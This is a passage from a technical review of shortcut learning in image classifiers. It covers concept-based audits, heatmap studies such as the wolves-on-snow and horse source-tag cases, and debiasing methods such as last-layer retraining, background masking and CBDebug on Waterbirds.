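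Rane and colleagues assume that the artefact's true importance is zero because the network never trained on it. This assumption is reasonable for a learned shortcut, but a network can still react to an unfamiliar object, especially if it covers part of a mole. They could have checked this by adding the artefact to individual images and measuring how the predictions changed.

ICON also detected the artefact when it was a real shortcut. Its score in the final layer rose from about 0% to 43% across ten networks trained with the artefact in 0% to 90% of melanoma images. However, the correlation between the artefact and melanoma in the audit data was only 0.30 for that test, so the skin experiments do not show whether ICON can detect a real microscope shortcut when the two nearly always occur together in that data.

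The ranking in step 4 could make that difficult. If *h* had a correlation of 0.80 with melanoma and 0.79 with the artefact, ICON would give melanoma 64% and the artefact less than 3%, although the two predict *h* almost equally well. Rane and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false alarms, but it can cause ICON to miss a shortcut that closely tracks the label. Auditors should therefore use images in which the shortcut and the label are only weakly correlated.

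Rane and colleagues used simulations so that they could compare each method with the true answer. They generated images in which 15 of 100 concepts affected the picture, trained 90 networks, and calculated how much each concept changed the activations. They measured each method's error as the share of importance it gave to the wrong concepts.

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Second-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
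| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Final output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON's main advantage was that it assigned little importance to concepts merely correlated with others. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the linear probe's scores for irrelevant concepts rose by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's rose by a factor of at most 1.2.

The ground truth in this test was each concept's share of the variance in a layer, which ICON estimates but probes were not designed to measure. A concept can change a hidden layer without affecting the prediction, and 13 of the 15 concepts in the simulated pictures were irrelevant to the label. Only the final output shows what the prediction depends on, and there a standard regression method was slightly more accurate than ICON.

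The evidence from brain scans is more direct. One network identified binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When the researchers trained another network on data in which sex was unrelated to drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%. In a network that predicts age, the probe ranked employment status and sex as the most important concepts after age, but ICON gave both a score of about zero. Removing the correlation between sex and age from the test data barely changed the network's errors, which supports ICON's result for sex. The researchers could not run the same test for employment status.

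Rane and colleagues acknowledge that ICON detects only linear relationships between concepts and activations and cannot identify a concept missing from its list. Missing concepts and non-linear ones both end up in the unexplained share, which was about 22% of the final output for the age network. Rane and colleagues also note that the results describe correlations, so a concept with a high score still needs a separate test.

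### Random concepts in post-hoc bottlenecks

Developers of post-hoc CBMs use concept vectors both to make predictions and to explain them, and often judge the vectors by the accuracy of the final labels. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show why this is a poor test by replacing the concept vectors with random ones, which have no meaning. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors, approaching that of the original network. Models with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than those with the same number of random vectors.

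A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network describes each image by two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and two random vectors turn them into these scores:

s₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ and s₂ = 3a₁ − a₂

We could call the scores "snow" and "red wing". The label predictor can still recover the original numbers:

a₁ = (s₁ + 2s₂)/7 and a₂ = (3s₁ − s₂)/7

In this extreme case of leakage, it can classify the image exactly as the original network did, while the explanation refers to snow and red wings.

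Real networks have hundreds or thousands of activations, but these may vary in far fewer independent directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if there are *m* such directions and the original classifier is linear, *m* random scores are enough to recover its predictions exactly. Real activations fit this assumption only approximately. With fewer than *m* scores, the recovery is imperfect, which is consistent with the gradual rise in accuracy on CIFAR-100.

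The researchers also studied what goes wrong with concept vectors that are meant to be meaningful. Developers rarely have concept labels for their own images, so they can either fit the vectors to another labeled dataset, whose images may look different, or have a model such as CLIP label their own images, though it makes mistakes.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested both approaches on Elements, a dataset of computer-generated objects with known shapes, colours and textures. They measured label accuracy with the model's learned label predictor and then with a fixed rule that gives the right class when the concepts are correct.

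| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Labels correct, learned predictor | Labels correct, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

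Label accuracy with the learned predictor was almost perfect in every case, so it revealed none of the problems. With the fixed rule, label accuracy fell to 21% for vectors fitted to very different images and to 4% for those fitted to labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector. Guessing would give about 3%. The detector often missed concepts that were present. Its 85% concept accuracy is probably high because most concepts are absent from any one image.

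The cosine similarities reported by Ramaswamy and colleagues should be interpreted carefully. The model trained with random errors identified 98% of the concepts, even though its concept vectors had a similarity of only 0.02 with the true directions.

To estimate the effect of different-looking images without concept labels, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two datasets apart from their activations. If ε is its error rate, the distance between the datasets is approximately

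d = 2(1 − 2ε)

The value of *d* is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it makes no mistakes. A theorem limits the concept error on the new images to the error on the old ones plus *d*/2 and some smaller terms. When *d* = 2, the limit is at least 1, so it is uninformative for errors measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In the experiments, however, *d* correlated above 0.9 with the actual increase in error, which makes it a promising warning sign, although the comparison covered only four artificial datasets.

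Labelling mistakes do the most harm when they follow a pattern. If c̃ is the label supplied by another model, *c* is the true label and *a* is the list of activations, the mistakes push the concept vector in the direction

average of (c̃ − c) · a

Labelling errors unrelated to the activations cancel out in the average used to compute the concept vector. But if the labelling model always tags "clouds" when it tags "sky", or "boat" whenever there is water, its errors are correlated with features of the scene, and the concept vector includes those features. A labelling model can therefore pass on a background shortcut even if the developer's own images don't change.

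Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labelling models by the average correlation between their errors and the activations. On Elements, Grounding DINO had the lowest correlation (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so it ranked best. Yet its concepts gave by far the worst results with the fixed rule. The ranking is not enough on its own, since it ignores how large the errors are and which concepts they affect.

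The paper also uses "faithful" in a narrower sense, to describe concept scores that match the true concepts as closely as possible on the developer's own images. If webbed feet nearly always appear near water in those images, a score based partly on water could meet that definition. The score would still not be grounded, because it would not depend only on visible feet.

### Decodable concepts that the network does not use

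A network does not necessarily rely on a concept that a probe can decode from it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested this in vision transformers trained to count objects. They used linear probes to read the count from tokens, the vectors for image patches, at different layers. They also moved tokens from one image's computation into another's to see whether the answer changed.

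In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, object tokens strongly affected the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. Replacing the final-layer tokens probably had no effect because such networks often take their answer from a separate summary token, and by the final layer information in the object tokens can no longer reach that token.

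*Representation Is Not Reliance*, a 2026 workshop paper, finds a similar difference for shortcuts. The researchers identified visual patterns that carried the shortcut in one network, then looked for them in a second network trained without the biased data. The patterns were still clearly separable there, and they predicted the label again when the researchers restored the correlation in the test data, so neither result is a sign that a network has learned the shortcut. Better evidence came from weakening the patterns inside the network, which changed how much its predictions relied on them.

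*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests explanation methods on classifiers trained with an artificial shortcut at 11 rates, from 0% to 100%. As a classifier relies more on the shortcut, a good explanation should give less weight to the real concepts. The weights from the paper's own method followed this pattern, with correlations of 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. These correlations show that the weights move in the right direction, but not that their size is correct.

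Interventions inside a network can also miss a concept that it uses. *Inference Dynamics* compares a network's activations for an image with those for a version without a particular cue, such as the background. At each layer, it replaces the activations at the cue's original position with those from the second version. The effect of the replacement at layer *l* is

W = (z − zₗ) / (z − z₀)

Here *z* is the original score for the predicted class, z₀ is the score when the cue is missing from the image, and zₗ is the score after the replacement. A value of 1 means the replacement removes the cue's whole effect, and 0 means it removes none.

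In more than 90% of the Waterbirds image pairs, W fell to a low value and stayed there, typically from about 60% of the way through the network. The background still affected the prediction, but its influence had spread beyond its original position. An analyst who changed only the late activations at the pond's position could therefore wrongly conclude that the network ignores water.

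## Studies of heatmaps and of the people who read them

Developers can make a heatmap without concept labels or new photographs, so they often try one first when looking for a shortcut. But they can miss the shortcut if the heatmap doesn't reflect what the model used, or if they don't know what to look for.

### Wolves on snow

The best-known demonstration is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME. LIME hides patches of an image, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to estimate how much each patch matters.

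To test LIME's explanations, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same images with LIME's explanations.

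| Students who | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but every student looked at the images twice, so some might have noticed the snow the second time without any explanation. The two mistakes were also strong hints that the classifier relied on snow. Because no student saw explanations of a good classifier, the study can't show whether LIME helps people distinguish good models from bad ones or just makes them more suspicious.

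Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues did include a better model, but the experiment used text instead of images. Crowd workers compared explanations of two classifiers that distinguished documents about atheism from documents about Christianity. The first scored 94.0% on the usual test data but 57.3% on web pages from other sources, because it relied on cues such as authors' names. The second scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Workers usually chose the second as the better one. However, a highlighted word is easier to interpret than a highlighted patch of an image.

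### A source tag on the horses

Nobody had planted the shortcut that Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides its output f(x) among the pixels, so that the pixels' relevances R_p add up to the output:

Σ R_p = f(x)

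One study examined heatmaps for an older type of image classifier trained on the Pascal VOC photographs. For some horses, the heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag.

When the researchers cut the tag out of the images, the older classifier's prediction of "horse" weakened greatly, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the predictions of a neural network trained on the same collection. The researchers used the heatmap to decide what to edit, but the evidence that the older classifier relied on the tag came from the edits.

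Inspecting thousands of heatmaps one by one is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps for a person to examine. For the horses, it found four groups: a horse with its rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide ones.

SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square images, so they had padded the photographs at the edges. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

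This is good evidence that people can find an unsuspected shortcut with heatmaps. But these people were experts in the method, and the padding was always at the edge of the image, which probably made the heatmaps easy to group. Successful searches also can't show how many shortcuts the same search would miss. To measure that, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

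In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), researchers trained models on images with every bird in front of the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. They compared the models' heatmaps with masks of the background and asked people whether they would recommend the model. Heatmaps could reveal the models' reliance on the background, but people who saw them remained unsure whether to recommend the model.

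Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, then asked what happens when the person doesn't know which signal to look for. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

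They also checked that the models had learned the shortcut. They added the signal to images that a model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the model switched to the class associated with the signal. A "shortcut model" switched more than 85% of the time, and a "normal model" less than 10% of the time for every signal.

The table compares heatmaps with an ideal one that marks only the planted signal. A similarity of 1 means the two are identical. Each range covers four common heatmap methods, and all the test images contained the signal.

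| Task | Model that used the tag | Model that ignored the tag | Model that used the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Arthritis | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dog breed | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

The heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also highlighted it when the model did not. For dog breeds, the similarity scores in the two cases had almost the same range. With the simplest method, the similarity was higher for the model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that used it (0.71). A developer who sees a highlighted tag should therefore remove it from the image and check whether the prediction changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

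The heatmaps were much worse at showing the blur than the tag. A heatmap shows only locations, and blur affects the whole background, whereas a tag has sharp edges and a fixed position. But the size of the difference is uncertain, because an appendix table that lists the blur under another name gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for it on hand X-rays, with no explanation of the discrepancy.

Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unknown signal by comparing the heatmaps of shortcut models and normal models on images without the signal. They conclude that these heatmaps would not alert a developer to the shortcut. Their results for the tag support this less clearly, because the heatmaps did differ for three of the four methods, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42. But two normal models might differ just as much, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. In any case, a developer who audits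 a single model has no normal model to compare it with.

Concept vectors had a similar limitation. With Kim and colleagues' method, testing for a "tag" or "stripes" concept revealed the shortcut, but testing for blur did not. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the scores for shortcut models and normal models did not differ significantly. The concept scores produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, however.

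One way to avoid naming concepts in advance is to cut images into segments and treat groups of similar segments as concepts. But the segmentation software isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested, and it could not isolate the stripes or the blur.

The researchers also ranked the training images by how much they influenced a prediction. When the test image had a tag, the most influential training images often had one too. To notice this, a developer would have to choose a tagged test image and recognise the tag as the common factor.

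### What people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers told only some participants that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: shortcut model | Warned: normal model | Warned: shortcut model |
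|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that had been warned and had seen concept scores for a shortcut model had a median below the middle of the scale. Concept scores are labeled with names, which probably made them easier to connect with the warning than highlighted regions were.

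Among people who had not been warned, those who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the shortcut model a median rating one point lower than the normal model. Those who saw no explanation gave both models a median rating of 4. Heatmaps and concept scores therefore made people more cautious about the shortcut model, but not enough to reject it. Influential training images also lowered the rating of the normal model, which suggests that they made people doubt both models rather than detect the shortcut.

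Together with the husky study, these results suggest that explanations are better for confirming a suspected shortcut than for finding an unknown one. The snow was easy to see and name, and nearly half the students already suspected it because of the two mistakes. The later bird study by Bogani and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because its participants were asked to identify birds rather than judge whether a model used a shortcut.

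### When the right region carries the wrong information

A heatmap can correctly outline a bird's bill even though the model's information comes partly from the wing, because the patch vectors in a vision transformer exchange information in every layer. By the last layer, the vector at the bill's position can also describe the wing and tail. Many models that explain their predictions in terms of parts use the final vectors at the bill's position to predict its colour, so that prediction can also depend on the wing and tail.

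Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured this effect. They named it after the figure of speech in which, for example, "the crown" stands for a monarchy. They obtained a vector for each part in two ways:

- **Late masking** runs the network on the whole image and then averages the final vectors within the part.
- **Early masking** blocks the exchange of information between parts in every layer, so the vector can depend only on the part's own patches.

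They then trained linear classifiers to predict attributes from each part's vector and calculated

part specificity = performance with the correct part − performance with other parts

Performance is mean average precision, which is 1 when every image with an attribute ranks above every image without it. If the vector for the mouth describes only the mouth, it should predict "smiling" much better than the vector for the hair does. The table shows results for four networks on CUB and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs.

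| Network | CUB, late | CUB, early | CelebA, late | CelebA, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

On CelebA, the wrong part of a face predicted an attribute almost as well as the correct part when masking was applied late. The correct part had a much larger advantage when masking was applied early, so most of the similarity under late masking came from information that had spread between patches inside the network.

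On CUB, the advantage of the correct part stayed small even with early masking. Isolating the parts can't remove real correlations between them, such as the one between the colours of a bird's head and wing.

These classifiers are linear probes, so they show that information about other parts is decodable, not that a particular model relies on it. Even so, this undermines the usual argument that a model must have used the bill because it attended to the bill.

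Aniraj and colleagues also tested masking on chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined signs of disease. In a network trained on chest X-rays, the image region that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped with the radiologists' outline in 53% of cases with late masking and 62% with early masking. For collapsed lungs, the overlap rose from 40% of cases to 90%, but every percentage reported for that condition is a multiple of ten, so the test may have included only about ten such X-rays.

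They then trained a model that finds the parts and processes each one separately. The overlap was 76%, compared with 58% for a model that used late masking. However, the new model also marked larger regions, often covering both lungs instead of one, and any contact with the outline counted as overlap. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger regions alone.

Processing the parts separately also made the predictions worse. Mean average precision on faces fell from 0.720 to 0.635, and AUC on chest X-rays fell from 0.876 to 0.810. Adding the scores from the model's first stage, which uses late masking, raised both figures above their original values. But the combined prediction again depends on vectors that mix the parts, so locality is no longer guaranteed.

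### Searching a whole dataset

OSCAR, introduced by Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, combines the heatmaps of a whole dataset to test for a suspected cue. It compares three models:

- The audited model predicts a label, such as blond hair.
- The cue model predicts the suspected cue, such as gender.
- The reference model predicts the same label as the audited model, but its training images are balanced so that the cue says little about the label.

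OSCAR divides each heatmap into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and takes each block's median rank across the test images. Linear regression then removes whatever the reference model's ranks can explain from the ranks of the other two models. If e_audited and e_cue are what remains, the measure of shortcut use is

ρ = corr(e_audited, e_cue)

A high ρ means the audited model differs from the reference model in the same places that the cue model does. The blocks that contribute most to ρ form a map of the suspected shortcut.

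The researchers tested OSCAR on hair colour and gender in CelebA, on fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and on Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. When the two attributes were strongly correlated in the training data, ρ was between 0.76 and 0.97. The results for the faces and X-rays are less impressive than they seem, because only 50 of the 10,000 training images broke the correlation. The audited model and the cue model had therefore learned almost the same task, so their heatmaps were likely to agree.

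A better test is whether ρ falls when the shortcut becomes weaker. It fell, and worst-group accuracy improved, as the researchers raised the share of exceptions to 40%. A linear probe would not have revealed this change, because its AUC for predicting gender from one hair-colour network was 0.98 with 50 exceptions and 0.97 after balanced training.

The map highlighted the area around the mouth and chin on faces, but on chest X-rays the signal was spread across the image, possibly because breast tissue casts a broad shadow. When the researchers used the maps to reduce the influence of shortcut regions and increase that of task regions, one network's worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8% on faces but only from 25.9% to 30.3% on X-rays. A second network also improved on faces but got slightly worse on X-rays. A map of locations is less useful when the cue is nearly everywhere, as it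 is with the blurred backgrounds.

An average over the whole dataset can also hide a cue that appears in different places in different images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore make a map for each image and sort the maps into recurring patterns, usually eight. They tested this on faces, chest X-rays, a new version of Waterbirds, tissue samples from different hospitals, and skin images from two collections. The researchers had introduced strong correlations into all five training sets.

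The patterns helped locate errors. In one of the face patterns, the model misclassified nine of the ten most typical images, most of which showed blond men. The researchers ranked new images by the error rates of their patterns, and the top 20% contained well over 20% of the errors. This ranking would save an auditor time, but the test did not measure whether an auditor who saw those images would recognise the cue.

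To check the maps, the researchers covered an eighth of each image. For one network on Waterbirds, covering the regions that the maps linked to the task lowered accuracy by 26.5 points, compared with 8.7 for random regions. Covering the regions linked to the shortcut raised accuracy by 1.3 points but widened the gap between the best and worst groups by 1.7 points. The test confirmed that the maps highlighted the birds but not that they highlighted the shortcut, possibly because covering an eighth of the image leaves most of a lake in view.

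The maps are also easy to misread. A block counts towards the shortcut if the audited model and the cue model both rank it higher than the reference model would predict, or if both rank it lower. A highlighted block can therefore be one that neither model uses much.

Unlike SpRAy, both methods need labels for the suspected cue, so they can test and locate a shortcut only if someone has already thought of it. Achara and colleagues suggest first using software to find groups of images with many errors, then testing possible causes one at a time. Someone would still have to work out what the images in a group have in common, which is difficult if the cue is a slight blur or a trace left by the camera.

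## Trials of methods for removing shortcuts

Developers who find or suspect a shortcut can change the training objective, the images, the network's features or the list of concepts. These changes may help the model label images with misleading backgrounds correctly, which raises worst-group accuracy, or they may make the explanation more faithful to what the model used. Most trials have measured only whether the labels improved.

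### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which gives small groups little weight. Group-robust training instead minimises the loss of whichever group the model currently handles worst:

worst-group loss = max L_g, taken over all groups *g*

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with an algorithm that gives each group a weight. After each batch of images, the algorithm multiplies a group's weight by e^(η·L_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η is a small positive number, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The network then trains on the weighted sum of the group losses. If it keeps misclassifying water birds on land, their weight grows, and a few dozen images can influence training as much as thousands of others.

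This method can fail if the network memorises the exceptions. A large network can learn the 56 water birds on land individually, which brings the loss of every group close to zero and leaves the method nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the new objective with a strong penalty on large weights or with early stopping. Worst-group accuracy had been lower with these measures in ordinary training, but they helped here because a network that can't memorise the exceptions has to reduce their loss in another way, such as by using the bird instead of the background.

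### Refitting the last layer

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in 2022, keeps a trained network's features and refits only the final layer. The new layer trains on a smaller set of images in which every combination of label and background is equally common.

The nature reserve's invented figures show what this changes. A reading of the bird was right in 90% of the photographs, and the background matched the label in 95%. Let each cue equal +1 when it indicates a water bird and −1 when it indicates a land bird. The best linear rule gives a cue that is right with probability *p* a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), so the score for "water bird" is

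2.2 · bird + 2.9 · background

When the background and the bird point to different labels, the model always follows the background. In a balanced set, the background matches the label only half the time, so its weight becomes log(0.5/0.5) = 0, while the bird's weight stays at 2.2. Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 90%, but average accuracy at the reserve falls from 95% to 90%.

Rubinstein and colleagues collected older results for ResNet-50, a common type of network. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.9% with group-robust training and 91.8% with last-layer retraining, compared with 60.0% for the standard network from 2019. In newer tests by Zaazou and Thomas, an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's features scored 61.6% in the worst group, and last-layer retraining raised this to 91.3%.

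The network therefore already had the features needed to recognise the bird, and the ordinary classifier had underused them. But CLIP had learned those features from internet images, so its result does not show that a network would learn them from biased photographs alone.

Worst-group accuracy also doesn't measure whether a concept explanation is faithful. The repair leaves the features unchanged, so a probe could still detect water backgrounds from them, leading an auditor to report a shortcut that the repair had removed.

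### Masking the background

OCCAM, a method by Rubinstein and colleagues, removes the background before classification and needs no further training. A segmentation model divides the image into regions. OCCAM places each region on a plain grey background, crops and enlarges it, then selects the region most likely to be the object. CLIP classifies only that region.

The researchers compared two ways of selecting the region. The realistic one picks the region that five CLIP models are most certain about on average. The other picks the region that gives the true label the highest probability, so it requires knowing that label.

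| Test | No masking | Region chosen without the label | Region chosen with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| CounterAnimal, gap between easy and hard photographs | 15.0 points | 8.8 points | 8.5 points |

UrbanCars contains pictures of cars with misleading backgrounds and accompanying objects. On ImageNet-9, masking made CLIP less accurate unless the software used the true label. Choosing the region that gives the most confident answer may select the background instead of the object, because a strip of lake can also produce a confident answer.

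Rubinstein and colleagues consider the last column a close approximation to classifying the true object. It probably overstates accuracy on tasks with two classes, because a prediction counts as correct if any one region leads to the right label. If the model guessed at random on each of ten regions in an image, at least one guess would be right 99.9% of the time.

More than half of the CounterAnimal gap remained after masking, so backgrounds may not be its main cause. Removing the background may not explain the whole reduction, because cropping also enlarges distant animals. A version that marked the object for the model but left the background in place reduced the gap only from 17.0 to 15.2 points.

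These trials measured predictions, not explanations. A heatmap for the final label could not highlight scenery that the classifier never received, but it also would not show why the software chose the region that it passed to the classifier.

### Features that ignore the background

Zaazou and Thomas change the features themselves. Their method relies on their finding that CLIP-like models represent a scene almost as the sum of its parts, so that

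vector for the scene ≈ vector for the object + vector for the background

The first stage pastes an object onto many random backgrounds, runs each picture through the original network, and averages the resulting vectors. The object's part of the vector stays the same, while the background's part approaches the average for all backgrounds. That average is the same for ducks and woodpeckers, so it does not help distinguish them. With *K* backgrounds, the variance of the background's part around that average shrinks in proportion to 1/*K*.

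The second stage trains the network to output this averaged vector, called an anchor, for the same object on new backgrounds. The loss is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the network's vector and the anchor. Developers can then fit an ordinary linear classifier to the new features, even using biased images.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the background matched the bird in 95% or 100% of the images used to train the final classifier.

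| Method | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear classifier | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.3% | – | 92.2% | – |
| Same pasted images, trained on labels | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| Anchor training | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

Last-layer retraining has no result at 100% because it needs some birds on the "wrong" background. Anchor training needs none at that point, but its earlier stages had already included birds on random backgrounds, which supplied the missing combinations. The network in the third row was trained on these extra images in the usual way and did worse, which indicates that the images do not explain the whole gain.

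Waterbirds was a fairly easy test because its birds and backgrounds came from CUB and Places, the same sources as the pasted ones. Results on unedited photographs are more informative. Anchor training raised SigLIP 2's worst-group accuracy from 36.3% to 56.7% when the model distinguished bramblings from bulbuls in CounterAnimal by comparing images with text. In another collection, training on pasted vehicles raised worst-group accuracy on cars and trucks by 30 points, although none of the pasted vehicles were trucks.

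A high score on pasted images can be misleading. In one variant, Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two random vectors, one for each class. The network's worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on pasted images, but only 11.7% on real photographs from a different source. It had learned to ignore the background but had lost most of its ability to recognize objects.

The method still works with rough outlines. Worst-group accuracy was 89.9% when the outlines included some scenery and 82.5% with rectangular boxes. The method cannot separate cues within the object, such as a duck's bill and feet. Zaazou and Thomas did not test explanations.

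### Why deleting a concept is not enough

Concept bottleneck models seem to offer a simpler way to remove shortcuts. If the list of concepts includes "lake" and "forest", a developer can set their contributions to zero. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) tried this on Waterbirds in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*.

Their model takes concept scores from CLIP and uses about ten concepts for each class. A CBM usually multiplies each score by a weight, but this one learns a curve for each concept and adds up the results. The researchers sorted the selected concepts by hand. They kept "hooked seabird beak", "duck-like body", "gull-like body" and "tree-clinging-like body", and removed those they judged to describe the background, such as "harbor", "lake", "sea" and "tree".

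| Accuracy | Land bird on water | Water bird on land | Land bird on land | Water bird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.0% | 34.9% | 99.6% | 89.3% |
| Background concepts removed | 97.7% | 11.7% | 100.0% | 36.1% |
| Removed, then retrained | 68.1% | 41.3% | 98.9% | 82.7% |

After the shortcut was removed without retraining, the model called most birds land birds. To see how this can happen, suppose a model answers "water bird" when −3 + 2 · bill + 4 · lake is above zero. A duck on a lake scores 3. Without the lake term it scores −1, even though its bill is visible, because the −3 was set to work with the lake term. A developer who tested only land birds on water would miss this failure, because "land bird" is the correct answer for all of them.

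The paper also reports that an ordinary linear CBM became a "trivial predictor" after its background concepts were removed, with 0% accuracy on both mismatched groups and 100% on both matched ones. These numbers do not fit that description, because a model that always gave the same label would get one kind of bird right on both backgrounds. They match a model that followed the background every time, which is hard to explain after the removal, so this row may contain an error.

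Retraining restored much of the lost accuracy. But although the label now depended only on four concepts that describe birds, the model was right about 98.9% of land birds on land and only 68.1% of those on water (last row of the table). The rarity of water birds in training cannot explain a difference between two groups of land birds. The scores for bills and bodies must have changed with the scenery. Deleting "lake" therefore removes the background from the explanation, but the background still affects the label through the scores for bird concepts.

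Removing a concept can do less harm when a model relies on it less. In another test by Bénard and colleagues, models learned to recognise beds from photographs that usually included a cat. Removing the unwanted concepts lowered a linear CBM's accuracy on beds from 78% to 0%, but the new model's accuracy fell only from 87% to 82%.

### CBDebug

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses a person's judgement of the concepts to change how the model trains. After the person marks the unwanted concepts and the software removes them, its method, CBDebug, has four steps:

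1. **Label.** The original model scores every training image for the unwanted concepts. An image with a high "lake" score probably shows a lake, so nobody has to label backgrounds by hand.
2. **Reweight.** The software pairs each image's scores with its class label, then makes a second table in which it shuffles the labels. It trains a classifier to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. If *s* is the estimated probability that an image's pair came from the shuffled table, the image gets the weight s/(1 − s). Pairs that are rare in the real data, such as "water bird" with a low "lake" score, get large weights.
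3. **Augment.** Images with low weights are the most likely to have an unwanted concept mixed into them. For example, the software may blend a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a water bird on a lake.
4. **Retrain.** The model trains again on the altered images, using the weights.

With a perfect classifier and perfect background scores, each group's weight would be the number of images expected in it if label and background were unrelated, divided by the actual number. If they were unrelated, about 825 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images would show water birds on land. Only 56 do, so each of those should have a weight of 14.7. The table compares these ideal weights with the average weights that CBDebug produced from one participant's choices.

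| Group | Training images | Ideal weight | CBDebug's average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Land bird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Water bird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Water bird on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

CBDebug's weights weaken the correlation but don't remove it. Land backgrounds account for about 88% of the total weight of land birds and 39% of the total weight of water birds, compared with 95% and 5% before weighting. The third step is meant to reduce the correlation further.

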